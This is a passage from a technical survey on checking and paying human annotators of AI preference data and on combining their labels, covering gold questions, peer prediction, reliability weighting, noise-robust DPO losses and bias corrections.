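The project also relied on written reasons. During training, annotators explained every choice, and auditors graded the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. In the main phase, the project asked for a reason for 28% of the annotations. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have written them with AI. Altogether it removed more than 350 annotators, about one for every ten who took part. The removals show that the project enforced its rules, but not how many of the removed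 annotators were careless or how many careless ones stayed.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

An annotator who always gives the same answer can pass several checks at once. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people judged whether AI-generated images were harmful, and all five attention checks showed harmless images. Someone who clicked "not at all harmful" every time would pass all five and never contradict themselves. The researchers noticed the problem and flagged annotators who gave that answer unusually often. They also looked for people who spent less than 10 to 15 seconds on most items but occasionally paused for a long time.

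In preference data, the equivalent is an annotator who always picks the longer response. They choose the same response whenever an item is repeated, even if the developer swaps the sides, so they look more reliable than a careful annotator. If the longer response is right in 80% of the gold questions, they get 80% of them right. Using a reward model to select gold questions may well favor ones where the longer response is right, because the model was trained on the choices of earlier annotators who liked long answers, and its predictions will be most confident when the better response is also longer.

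The solution is to include gold questions in which the shorter response is right. In the tenant example, one response could give the correct notice period in two sentences while the other fills a page and gets it wrong. An annotator who chooses by length on a fifth of the items will miss a fifth of these questions, so 14 are enough to bring the chance of a perfect score below 5%. The longer response should still be right in about half of the gold questions overall, or annotators may learn to pick the shorter one. The same approach works for headings, bullet points and a confident tone.

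Gold questions chosen by a model are also a poor test for AI use, because another model is likely to get them right. To catch people who copy a chatbot, the developer needs questions that experts agree on and popular chatbots get wrong. Such questions are scarce, since the best model in Kohli's test was right on 95.5% of pairs, which leaves only 45 suitable pairs in 1,000. A new model may get those right too. People also make some of the same mistakes as chatbots, so the developer should look for a pattern over many questions.

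Strategic annotators are the hardest to catch, because they can pass every check and lie only where they care about the outcome. The developer can make this harder by writing gold questions on topics where steering is most likely. If someone may be promoting a brand, for example, some gold questions should include a response that recommends the brand but is clearly worse. The annotator then has to choose between helping the brand and passing the check. They can still favour the brand in close comparisons, where no gold question is possible.

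### Bonuses and proportional pay

A developer that can measure the quality of annotators' work can tie pay to it. The simplest way is to give a bonus to everyone who passes a test, although, as noted earlier, annotators then tend to do just enough to pass.

An annotator whose score is near the pass mark has a strong reason to try harder, because slightly more care makes the bonus much more likely. Well above the mark, extra care makes almost no difference. Suppose the pass mark is 90% on gold questions, which an annotator with η = 0.8 scores on average. To have a 95% chance of the bonus, an annotator needs an η of about 0.88 if the test has 100 questions, but only about 0.83 if it has 1,000. A developer who adds questions should therefore raise the pass mark.

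Even with the right pass mark, some careful annotators will miss the bonus through bad luck. Most people dislike that risk and want higher pay for accepting it, so the developer pays more than it would if it could see each annotator's effort and pay for it directly.

Proportional pay adds the same amount for each correct answer, so one unlucky answer reduces an annotator's pay only slightly, whereas it could lose them an entire all-or-nothing bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that under proportional pay the developer's loss compared with the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked items, and that no other payment scheme can shrink it at a faster rate. With a bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to 44% with a bonus. These rates describe how quickly the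 loss falls as n grows, so a bonus could still be better when there are only a few checks.

The quality of the check also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much information each checked item gives about effort with c²/(1 − c²η²), where c is 1 − δ for repeated items. At η = 0.9, this is 2.36 for repeated items with δ = 0.1 and 0.097 for expert agreement with c = 0.3, so one repeated item gives as much information as about 24 expert-checked ones.

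However, this comparison assumes that inattentive annotators flip coins. The earlier example of an annotator who earns $1 per comparison shows what can happen if they don't. Careful reading takes six minutes and clicking takes one, so at $10 an hour, reading costs the annotator 83 cents' worth of extra time. Careful annotators match themselves on 95% of repeated items and guessers on 50%. For those 45 points to be worth 83 cents, pay per comparison has to be

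pay = $1.85 × (share of matching answers) − $0.76

Under this formula, a careful annotator gets $1.00 for six minutes and a guesser gets 17 cents for one minute. Both earn about $10 an hour, so a slightly steeper formula would make careful work pay better than guessing. But someone who always picks the longer response matches their own earlier answers every time and gets $1.09 for a minute's work, or about $65 an hour.

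Basing pay on gold questions avoids this if the longer response is right in exactly half of them. Careful annotators get all of them right, so the formula becomes $1.67 times the share of correct answers, minus $0.67. Someone who always picks the longer response gets half right and earns the same 17 cents as a guesser. Repeated items are better for deciding whose work to review than for setting pay.

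Hourly pay reduces the problem because annotators no longer earn more per hour by clicking quickly. A smaller reward for accuracy may then be enough, and annotators can count on most of their income.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works in preference annotation. Liu, Cai and colleagues offered the bonus to all 90 people, so their experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful. In *Bias in the Loop*, a small bonus for the most accurate people made no meaningful difference. The theory helps developers avoid schemes that reward the wrong behaviour, but they should still test a bonus on a random half of annotators before relying on it.

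### Paying annotators for agreeing with each other

Gold questions don't exist for matters of taste, so economists have designed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, that base each annotator's pay on how their answers compare with other annotators' answers. The simplest version pays two annotators whenever they give the same answer. Both can then earn the maximum without reading anything if they always choose the first response.

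Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes the simplest form of the payment. An annotator gains a point if their answer matches another annotator's on the same item, and loses a point if their answer on one item matches the other's on a different item. As *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) explains, annotators should earn money only for agreeing more often than chance would predict.

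Suppose the better response, the longer response and the AI's favourite each come first in half the pairs. Suppose also that careful annotators pick the better response 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two careful annotators then agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The table shows the average payment in points for several combinations.

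| Two annotators | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One reads carefully, one flips coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always choose the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always choose the longer response | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Both copy the same AI | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if the points are worth enough to cover the effort, careful, honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that no annotator gains by changing their behaviour alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. But the proof assumes that annotators who make no effort do no better than chance and that annotators' answers have only the truth in common. The last two rows of the table break that second assumption. Annotators can easily agree by relying on length or AI, and either way they earn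 almost three times as much as they would by reading carefully.

If length is unrelated to quality and everyone else reads carefully, an annotator who always picks the longer response earns nothing, because their choices match the others' only half the time. This shortcut becomes more profitable as others adopt it. If a share q of the other annotators choose by length, choosing by length earns 0.50q on average and careful reading earns 0.18(1 − q). Choosing by length earns more once q passes 26%, or at an even lower share if we count the time it saves.

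Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed the test for AI use described in the previous section to remove this advantage. It compares annotators only within groups of pairs on which the developer's own AI gave the same answer. In most of their simulations, having that AI label half the pairs was enough to beat the ordinary version of the payment.

A developer could treat length in the same way by separating pairs whose first response is longer from pairs whose second response is longer. Annotators who always pick the longer response would then give the same answer throughout each group and earn nothing. This works for any shortcut, but only if the developer has thought of it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also warn that an annotator who reads the pair first and then blends their own judgement with the AI's is much harder to catch, and that detecting this could require many items with known answers.

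Peer prediction also suits preference data poorly because Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a right answer that nobody can see. When people simply like different things, a careful annotator with unusual tastes may agree with others on only 40% of pairs and would lose 0.10 points per pair. The payment would give that person a reason to predict what other people like. Annotators would also earn just as much if they all reversed every label, because they would still agree with each other.

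People may quickly learn which untruthful answers pay more. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews a 2014 experiment in which people on Mechanical Turk played a simple game with an older form of peer prediction and could see what each combination of answers would earn. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. People who had no financial reason to be truthful were more honest. But telling the truth took no effort in that game, and comparing two long responses takes effort, so annotators without any incentive might do worse than those players.

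Dasgupta and Ghosh argue that checking random items against known answers is too wasteful at a large scale. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They show that many peer-prediction schemes have equilibria in which nobody makes an effort, and that checking some answers against those of a trusted evaluator gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks. For preference data, spot checks seem the better basis for pay, since many annotators can answer the same gold questions. However, a small set of gold questions will soon stop being useful, because annotators who compare notes will recognise the repeated ones. Peer scores are easy to calculate when several annotators label the same pairs, and can help a developer decide whose work to review.

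### Payments meant to stop steering

All of these payments are designed for annotators who want money and would rather not work hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts peer prediction with payments for people who care what the trained model does. The best known are Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which charge each participant for the harm their report causes everyone else.

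Imagine ten people who must choose between an accurate model and one that promotes a certain brand. Accuracy is worth $1 to each of nine people, and the promotion is worth $5 to the tenth. If everyone is honest, accuracy wins by $9 to $5. The tenth person could win by claiming that the promotion is worth $10, but would then have to pay the $9 that the others lose. Paying $9 for something worth $5 would leave them $4 worse off than if they had been honest.

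VCG payments don't discourage carelessness. An annotator who doesn't care how the model behaves has nothing to gain from lying, but also has no reason to read the responses. A bonus for accuracy gives this annotator a reason to read them, but a strategic annotator may be willing to lose the bonus to influence the model.

VCG payments are also hard to imagine in ordinary annotation work, because contractors would have to put a dollar value on the model's behaviour and pay their employer whenever their labels changed the outcome. The payments might suit a few companies that train a shared model and each want it to behave differently, since those companies know what they stand to gain and can afford to pay.

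## Combining labels and training on them

Checks and pay influence how annotators work, but some bad labels always get through. The developer must then decide which labels to keep, how much weight to give each, and whether to adjust the training objective to account for the remaining errors. Every method relies on an assumption about how the errors arose, and can make the data worse if that assumption is wrong.

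### When majority voting works

The simplest method is to have several annotators label each pair and keep the majority's choice. If each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of seven 87%. Voting lowers accuracy when each annotator is right less than half the time. For example, if each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

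For a majority vote to help, annotators need to be right more than half the time on each kind of pair, not just on average. Suppose annotators who favour long responses are right 90% of the time when the longer response is better, but only 40% of the time when the shorter one is. If both cases are equally common, a single annotator is right 65% of the time. A majority of five is right on 99% of the first kind of pair and 32% of the second, which again averages 65%. The developer has paid for five times as many labels, but they have only made the bias towards length more consistent.

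Voting also hides how strong a preference is, because a 3–2 vote produces the same label as a 5–0 vote. If 60% of careful annotators prefer response A, a majority of five will prefer it 68% of the time, so the estimated score gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. The larger gap is useful when one answer is correct and the 40% are mistaken. When people have different tastes, training on every label separately is better.

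### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a hurried one equally. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy from the labels alone and weight their votes accordingly. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels. It works in four steps:

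1. Guess the better response in each pair, for example from the majority vote.
2. Count how often each annotator's labels match those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability that each response is better, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If an annotator is right with probability p, their vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of being right. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If the 90% annotator picks response A and two 60% annotators pick B, A wins by 2.20 to about 0.8 and has an 80% chance of being the better response. A simple majority of these three annotators is right 79% of the time, while the weighted vote is right 90% of the time.

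The method can estimate accuracy without an answer key because accurate annotators agree with others more often. In this example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while the other two agree with each other on 52%. If all three do better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% produce those rates. But 52% is so close to 50% that all three would need to label thousands of the same pairs to distinguish the two rates.

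An annotator who is right only 10% of the time, perhaps because they mixed up the buttons, gets a weight of −2.20. Their votes then count towards the response they rejected, which recovers the information in their labels.

The full method also records which mistakes each annotator makes, such as marking a tie to avoid deciding. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that, in a simulation with independent votes, this method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. A simpler rule with one reliability weight per annotator barely improved on majority voting, and gave the same results as it with three votes. The choice of weights also matters, because weights proportional to accuracy would let the two 60% annotators above outvote the 90% annotator by 1.2 to 0.9.

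The gains for preference training have been smaller. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on MultiPref, and its win rate on a test of difficult requests rose from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6% with their method, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Their method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and excluded ties from training, so some of the gain may come from dropping close pairs. The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to annotators with very few labels, so a low score is a poor reason to dismiss someone.

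### When agreement looks like reliability

The weighting fails when annotators share a source of error. Suppose the two 60% annotators now copy the same chatbot, which is also right 60% of the time. They agree on every pair, so the majority is always the chatbot's choice. The method then estimates that the copiers are 100% accurate and the best annotator 58%. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because these estimates already fit the labels perfectly. Two annotators who always pick the longer response would have the same effect.

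Gold questions can reduce this problem if the developer fixes their answers before the calculation starts. The copiers can't outvote a known answer, so their mistakes on those questions lower their weights. This works only if the chatbot or shortcut gets some of the gold questions wrong.

A strategic annotator can also keep a high weight by lying selectively. Someone who labels honestly on 95% of pairs, with 90% accuracy, and picks the worse response on the other 5% is still right 85.5% of the time. Their weight is 1.77, enough to outvote two annotators with 60% accuracy on the topic they are trying to influence. Estimating accuracy separately for each sensitive topic would expose them, but only if that topic has enough labels.

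### Inferring whether users paid attention

Reliability weighting requires several people to label the same pair, which is difficult when users write their own prompts. Cai and Li avoid the need for repeated labels by having a stronger and a weaker model each write one of the responses. If careful readers prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time, a user with an effort level η of 0.98 should pick it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with η = 0.2 in about 27 of 50.

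The algorithm repeatedly estimates each user's η from their choices and the current estimate of how effort varies across users, then uses the results to update that estimate. In the main version, the developer must already know how often careful readers prefer the stronger model.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They trained a Qwen model with DPO, either on all the labels or on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one scenario and from 58% to 64% in another. With prompts from a different dataset, the gains were six points and one point.

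The first scenario suited the filter unusually well because exactly 20% of the simulated users were careless. A developer wouldn't know that share in advance, and might remove too few users and leave careless labels in the data, or remove too many and have little left to train on.

Filtering also helps only when the two models differ in quality. When careful readers preferred the stronger model 74% of the time, filtering raised the win rate from 60% to 64%. When the same model wrote both responses, attentive and careless users were indistinguishable and filtering had no effect. Perfect knowledge of each user's effort would have produced a win rate of 67% in both cases.

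Real users may be harder to classify than simulated ones. Someone who prefers the weaker model's short answers would look careless, and someone who always picks the longer response would look attentive if the stronger model writes more. The method is therefore better suited to removing people who click at random than to ranking everyone else.

### Correcting for random flips

A developer can also keep every label and correct the training formula for random errors. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. The loss for a label is small when the model's scores agree with it. If ε (epsilon) is the flip rate, the correction is

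corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the errors cancel out and leave the loss that the correct labels would have produced. The same correction for the share of votes a response gets is

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When a fifth of annotators answer at random, choosing each label half the time, ε is 0.1 and a true share of 60% appears as 58%. The correction turns 58% back into 60%. An older remedy, label smoothing, adds a little of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident and would move the 58% closer to 50%, to 56%.

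In one experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels and then trained a small model to write positive film reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reviews scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the correction, which matched the score with clean labels. But the correction does not restore the information lost to the reversals, so the developer still needs many more labels to reach the same precision.

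The correction assumes that the developer knows ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by testing several values on other data, but in a real project that data's labels contain errors too. If the true rate is 10% and the developer sets ε at 30%, the correction turns the observed 58% into 70%, making a mild preference look much stronger.

The correction also assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. In the earlier example where a fifth of annotators always pick the longer response, response A's share falls from 60% to 48%. With ε = 0.1, the correction changes 48% to 47.5%, slightly further from the true 60%. The same happens if those annotators vote against A to steer the model.

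### A correction that tolerates a high setting

Wang and colleagues developed a correction for developers who don't know the exact flip rate. Let Δ (delta) be the score gap in favour of the response that the annotator chose, and let a be ε/(1 − ε). The loss is

loss = −ln[(e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)]

Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary loss for a Bradley–Terry model whose labels flip at rate ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected the same loss as biased. Wang and colleagues prove that minimizing it still gives the right answer when the developer sets ε too high.

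With 40% of labels reversed, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on dialogue from 69.8% under ordinary DPO to 85.6%. With the original labels, it raised the win rate from 85.4% to 90.8%.

The improvement comes partly from giving less weight to surprising labels. When a label contradicts a score gap of 3, its weight is 0.95 in ordinary training and 0.12 under the new loss with ε set at 0.2. This limits the damage from mistakes, but it also heavily discounts honest disagreement and labels that could correct a shared bias.

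The proof that a high setting is harmless assumes that all careful people would choose the same response. If they honestly split 60 to 40 in favor of the first response and nobody makes a mistake, setting ε to 0.4 makes the model predict that everyone prefers it. Wang and colleagues' tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because GPT-5 picked a winner in each comparison. The method therefore suits questions with a correct answer better than questions of taste.

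### Adjusting for a bias the developer can name

Corrections for random flips don't remove a bias that annotators share, but a developer who can name the bias can add it to the formula. In the bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) of Ferrara and colleagues, each annotator has a bias term b for a declared attribute, such as length:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂ + b(g₁ − g₂))))

Here g is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates b along with the language model. If b is 0.7 for length and the model currently scores two responses equally, a label for the longer one has a weight of 0.33 and a label for the shorter one has a weight of 0.67. In ordinary DPO, both would have a weight of 0.5. A label for the shorter response has more influence because the annotator chose that response despite the bias.

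DPO had raised the probability of a woman's name to about 0.96 on the data with planted biases. BA-DPO lowered it to 0.55 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one. Across both kinds of name and both models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift DPO had caused. On MultiPref's real labels, it removed 45% to 51% of the length DPO had added. The smaller model's answers grew by about 50 tokens instead of 96.

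Removing half the added length may be the right amount, since longer answers are sometimes better. After ordinary DPO, the smaller model's scores predicted annotators' choices 13 percentage points more accurately when one response was much longer than the other. BA-DPO reduced that difference to between zero and two points, which suggests that the correction worked.

A single bias term for everyone worked about as well as a separate term for each annotator, because the language model isn't given the annotators' identities. But separate terms can help the developer investigate annotators. In the simulation, the estimated biases had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the planted ones. If a few annotators are promoting a brand, their bias terms should stand out when the developer declares brand mentions as the attribute.

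Methods that balance disagreements between groups removed much less of the planted shift. One of them removed only 4% to 18%, because it reweights groups with different preferences and most of the bias was common to all the groups.

### Why labels can't separate bias from quality

Votes alone can't show whether annotators share a bias toward an attribute or the attribute really makes responses better. If the longer response wins 67% of comparisons, its advantage in log-odds is about 0.7, and any split of that advantage between bias and quality predicts the same votes.

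The choice can have a large effect on the trained model. With β at 0.1, treating 0.5 points as quality instead of bias multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^5, or about 148. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, training treats the shared preference as bias by default, so the model shows the attribute at roughly the same rate as before training and keeps any bias it already had. The developer can choose a different target rate, but has to justify it with something other than the labels.

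Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgements from people known to be unbiased. The earlier test with padded responses also gives useful evidence about length bias.

### Using the median against exaggeration

An annotator who exaggerates can shift an average as far as they like. Kleine Buening and colleagues limit this by estimating each annotator's reward weights from that person's labels and taking the median weight for each feature. The table gives the estimated weights that five annotators place on brevity.

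| Situation | Estimated weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest and careful | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The fifth exaggerates | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 9.0 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| All make less effort (θ = 0.5) | 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The first three flip coins | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.32 | 0 |

The fifth annotator is already above the median, so claiming a weight of 9 does not change the median. They could move it only by claiming a weight below 0.4, which would lower it and make the model less brief than they want.

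Taking the median does not restore information lost to carelessness. When everyone's judgements become more random, all the weights shrink, and so does the median. If three of the five annotators choose at random, the median falls to zero, even though both careful annotators value brevity. The mean is then closer to the truth. If the median falls to zero for every feature, the developer has no basis in the labels for preferring one model over another.

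Even careful annotators need to label many items each. To allow for uncertainty, the method considers a range of plausible weights for each person and chooses the model with the best worst case. Part of its possible error grows with the number of annotators and shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels from each. If the number of annotators doubles, each person must provide four times as many labels to keep that part constant.

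The guarantee also assumes that the developer can train a model to have any combination of features, such as extreme brevity and extreme thoroughness. Real models have to compromise between such features, so some incentive to lie may remain. The method would be most useful for a small group whose members each supply many labels and care about the result.

### When filtering removes honest minorities

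Developers often remove annotators who disagree with their colleagues, but this can remove honest people before careless ones. Suppose that, of 100 careful annotators, 80 pick the more detailed response 80% of the time and the other 20 pick it only 20% of the time. Someone in the larger group agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on about 61% of pairs, and someone in the smaller group on about 39%. Someone who flips a coin agrees on 50%, so an agreement filter would remove the smaller group first. The more detailed response's share of the labels would then rise from 68% to 80%.

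Reliability weighting can be even worse for the minority. If the method takes the larger group's choices as correct, someone in the smaller group seems to be right only 20% of the time and gets a weight of −1.39. Their vote for a short answer then counts as evidence for the detailed one.

*NUTMEG* (2025) addresses this problem with a model that uses information about annotators' backgrounds to search for systematic differences between groups while reducing the influence of unreliable labels. But the developer has to collect personal information, and people's tastes in chatbot answers may not follow the recorded groups.

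Carelessness probably accounts for less than half of the disagreement in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research that found disagreement in over 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Deleting every disputed pair would therefore remove at least three pairs disputed for other reasons for each one disputed purely because of an error.

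Whether disagreement counts against an annotator depends on what the developer asked annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that agreement is a reasonable test when annotators apply the developer's standards or report facts, but not when they report the preferences of a population or have authority to decide for themselves. In the tenant example, annotators should agree on whether the cited clause exists, but they may disagree on whether a draft letter makes the answer better.

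### Separating lasting disagreement from noise

If annotators split 50 to 50 on a pair, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may be choosing at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of single anonymous votes can separate the two cases, but repeated items can.

Researchers can compare how often two annotators disagree with how often one annotator answers the same question differently the second time. If the rates are 42% and 20%, the 22-point gap comes from lasting differences between people, and the other 20 points come from inattention, wavering or a lack of opinion. A "no preference" button helps identify lack of opinion. The calculation assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer.

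Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated ones for each pair. Few projects could pay for that many labels per pair, but a developer can average the two rates over many similar pairs. Averaging them separately for each topic would show where training on a single majority verdict loses the most.

Annotators who persistently disagree with others are not always honest, since people who follow a shortcut or promote a brand also repeat their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues propose giving more weight in reward-model training to annotators whose answers are consistent, which would also give more weight to these shortcut-takers and promoters.

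Removing labels because of how someone worked is safer than removing them because of which response they chose. Failed gold questions on clear pairs are good evidence, as are submissions too fast for anyone to have read the text. Records of how annotators read may eventually help too; de Langis and colleagues suggest using them to distinguish differences of opinion from poor annotation.

The developer should then compare the results with and without the removed annotators. Removing annotators who answer at random should move each response's share of the votes further from 50%, but seldom to the other side of it. If many majorities reverse, as in the disputed 18.6% of harm verdicts, the removed annotators may have had different views, or the majorities may have been too small to trust. It is worth having careful readers judge a sample of the reversed pairs before training on either version.

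These comparisons require the original labels. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping them with anonymous annotator identifiers and recording missing answers separately from negative ones. HelpSteer2 has no such identifiers, so Huang and colleagues had to treat all labels in the same list position as if they came from one annotator.
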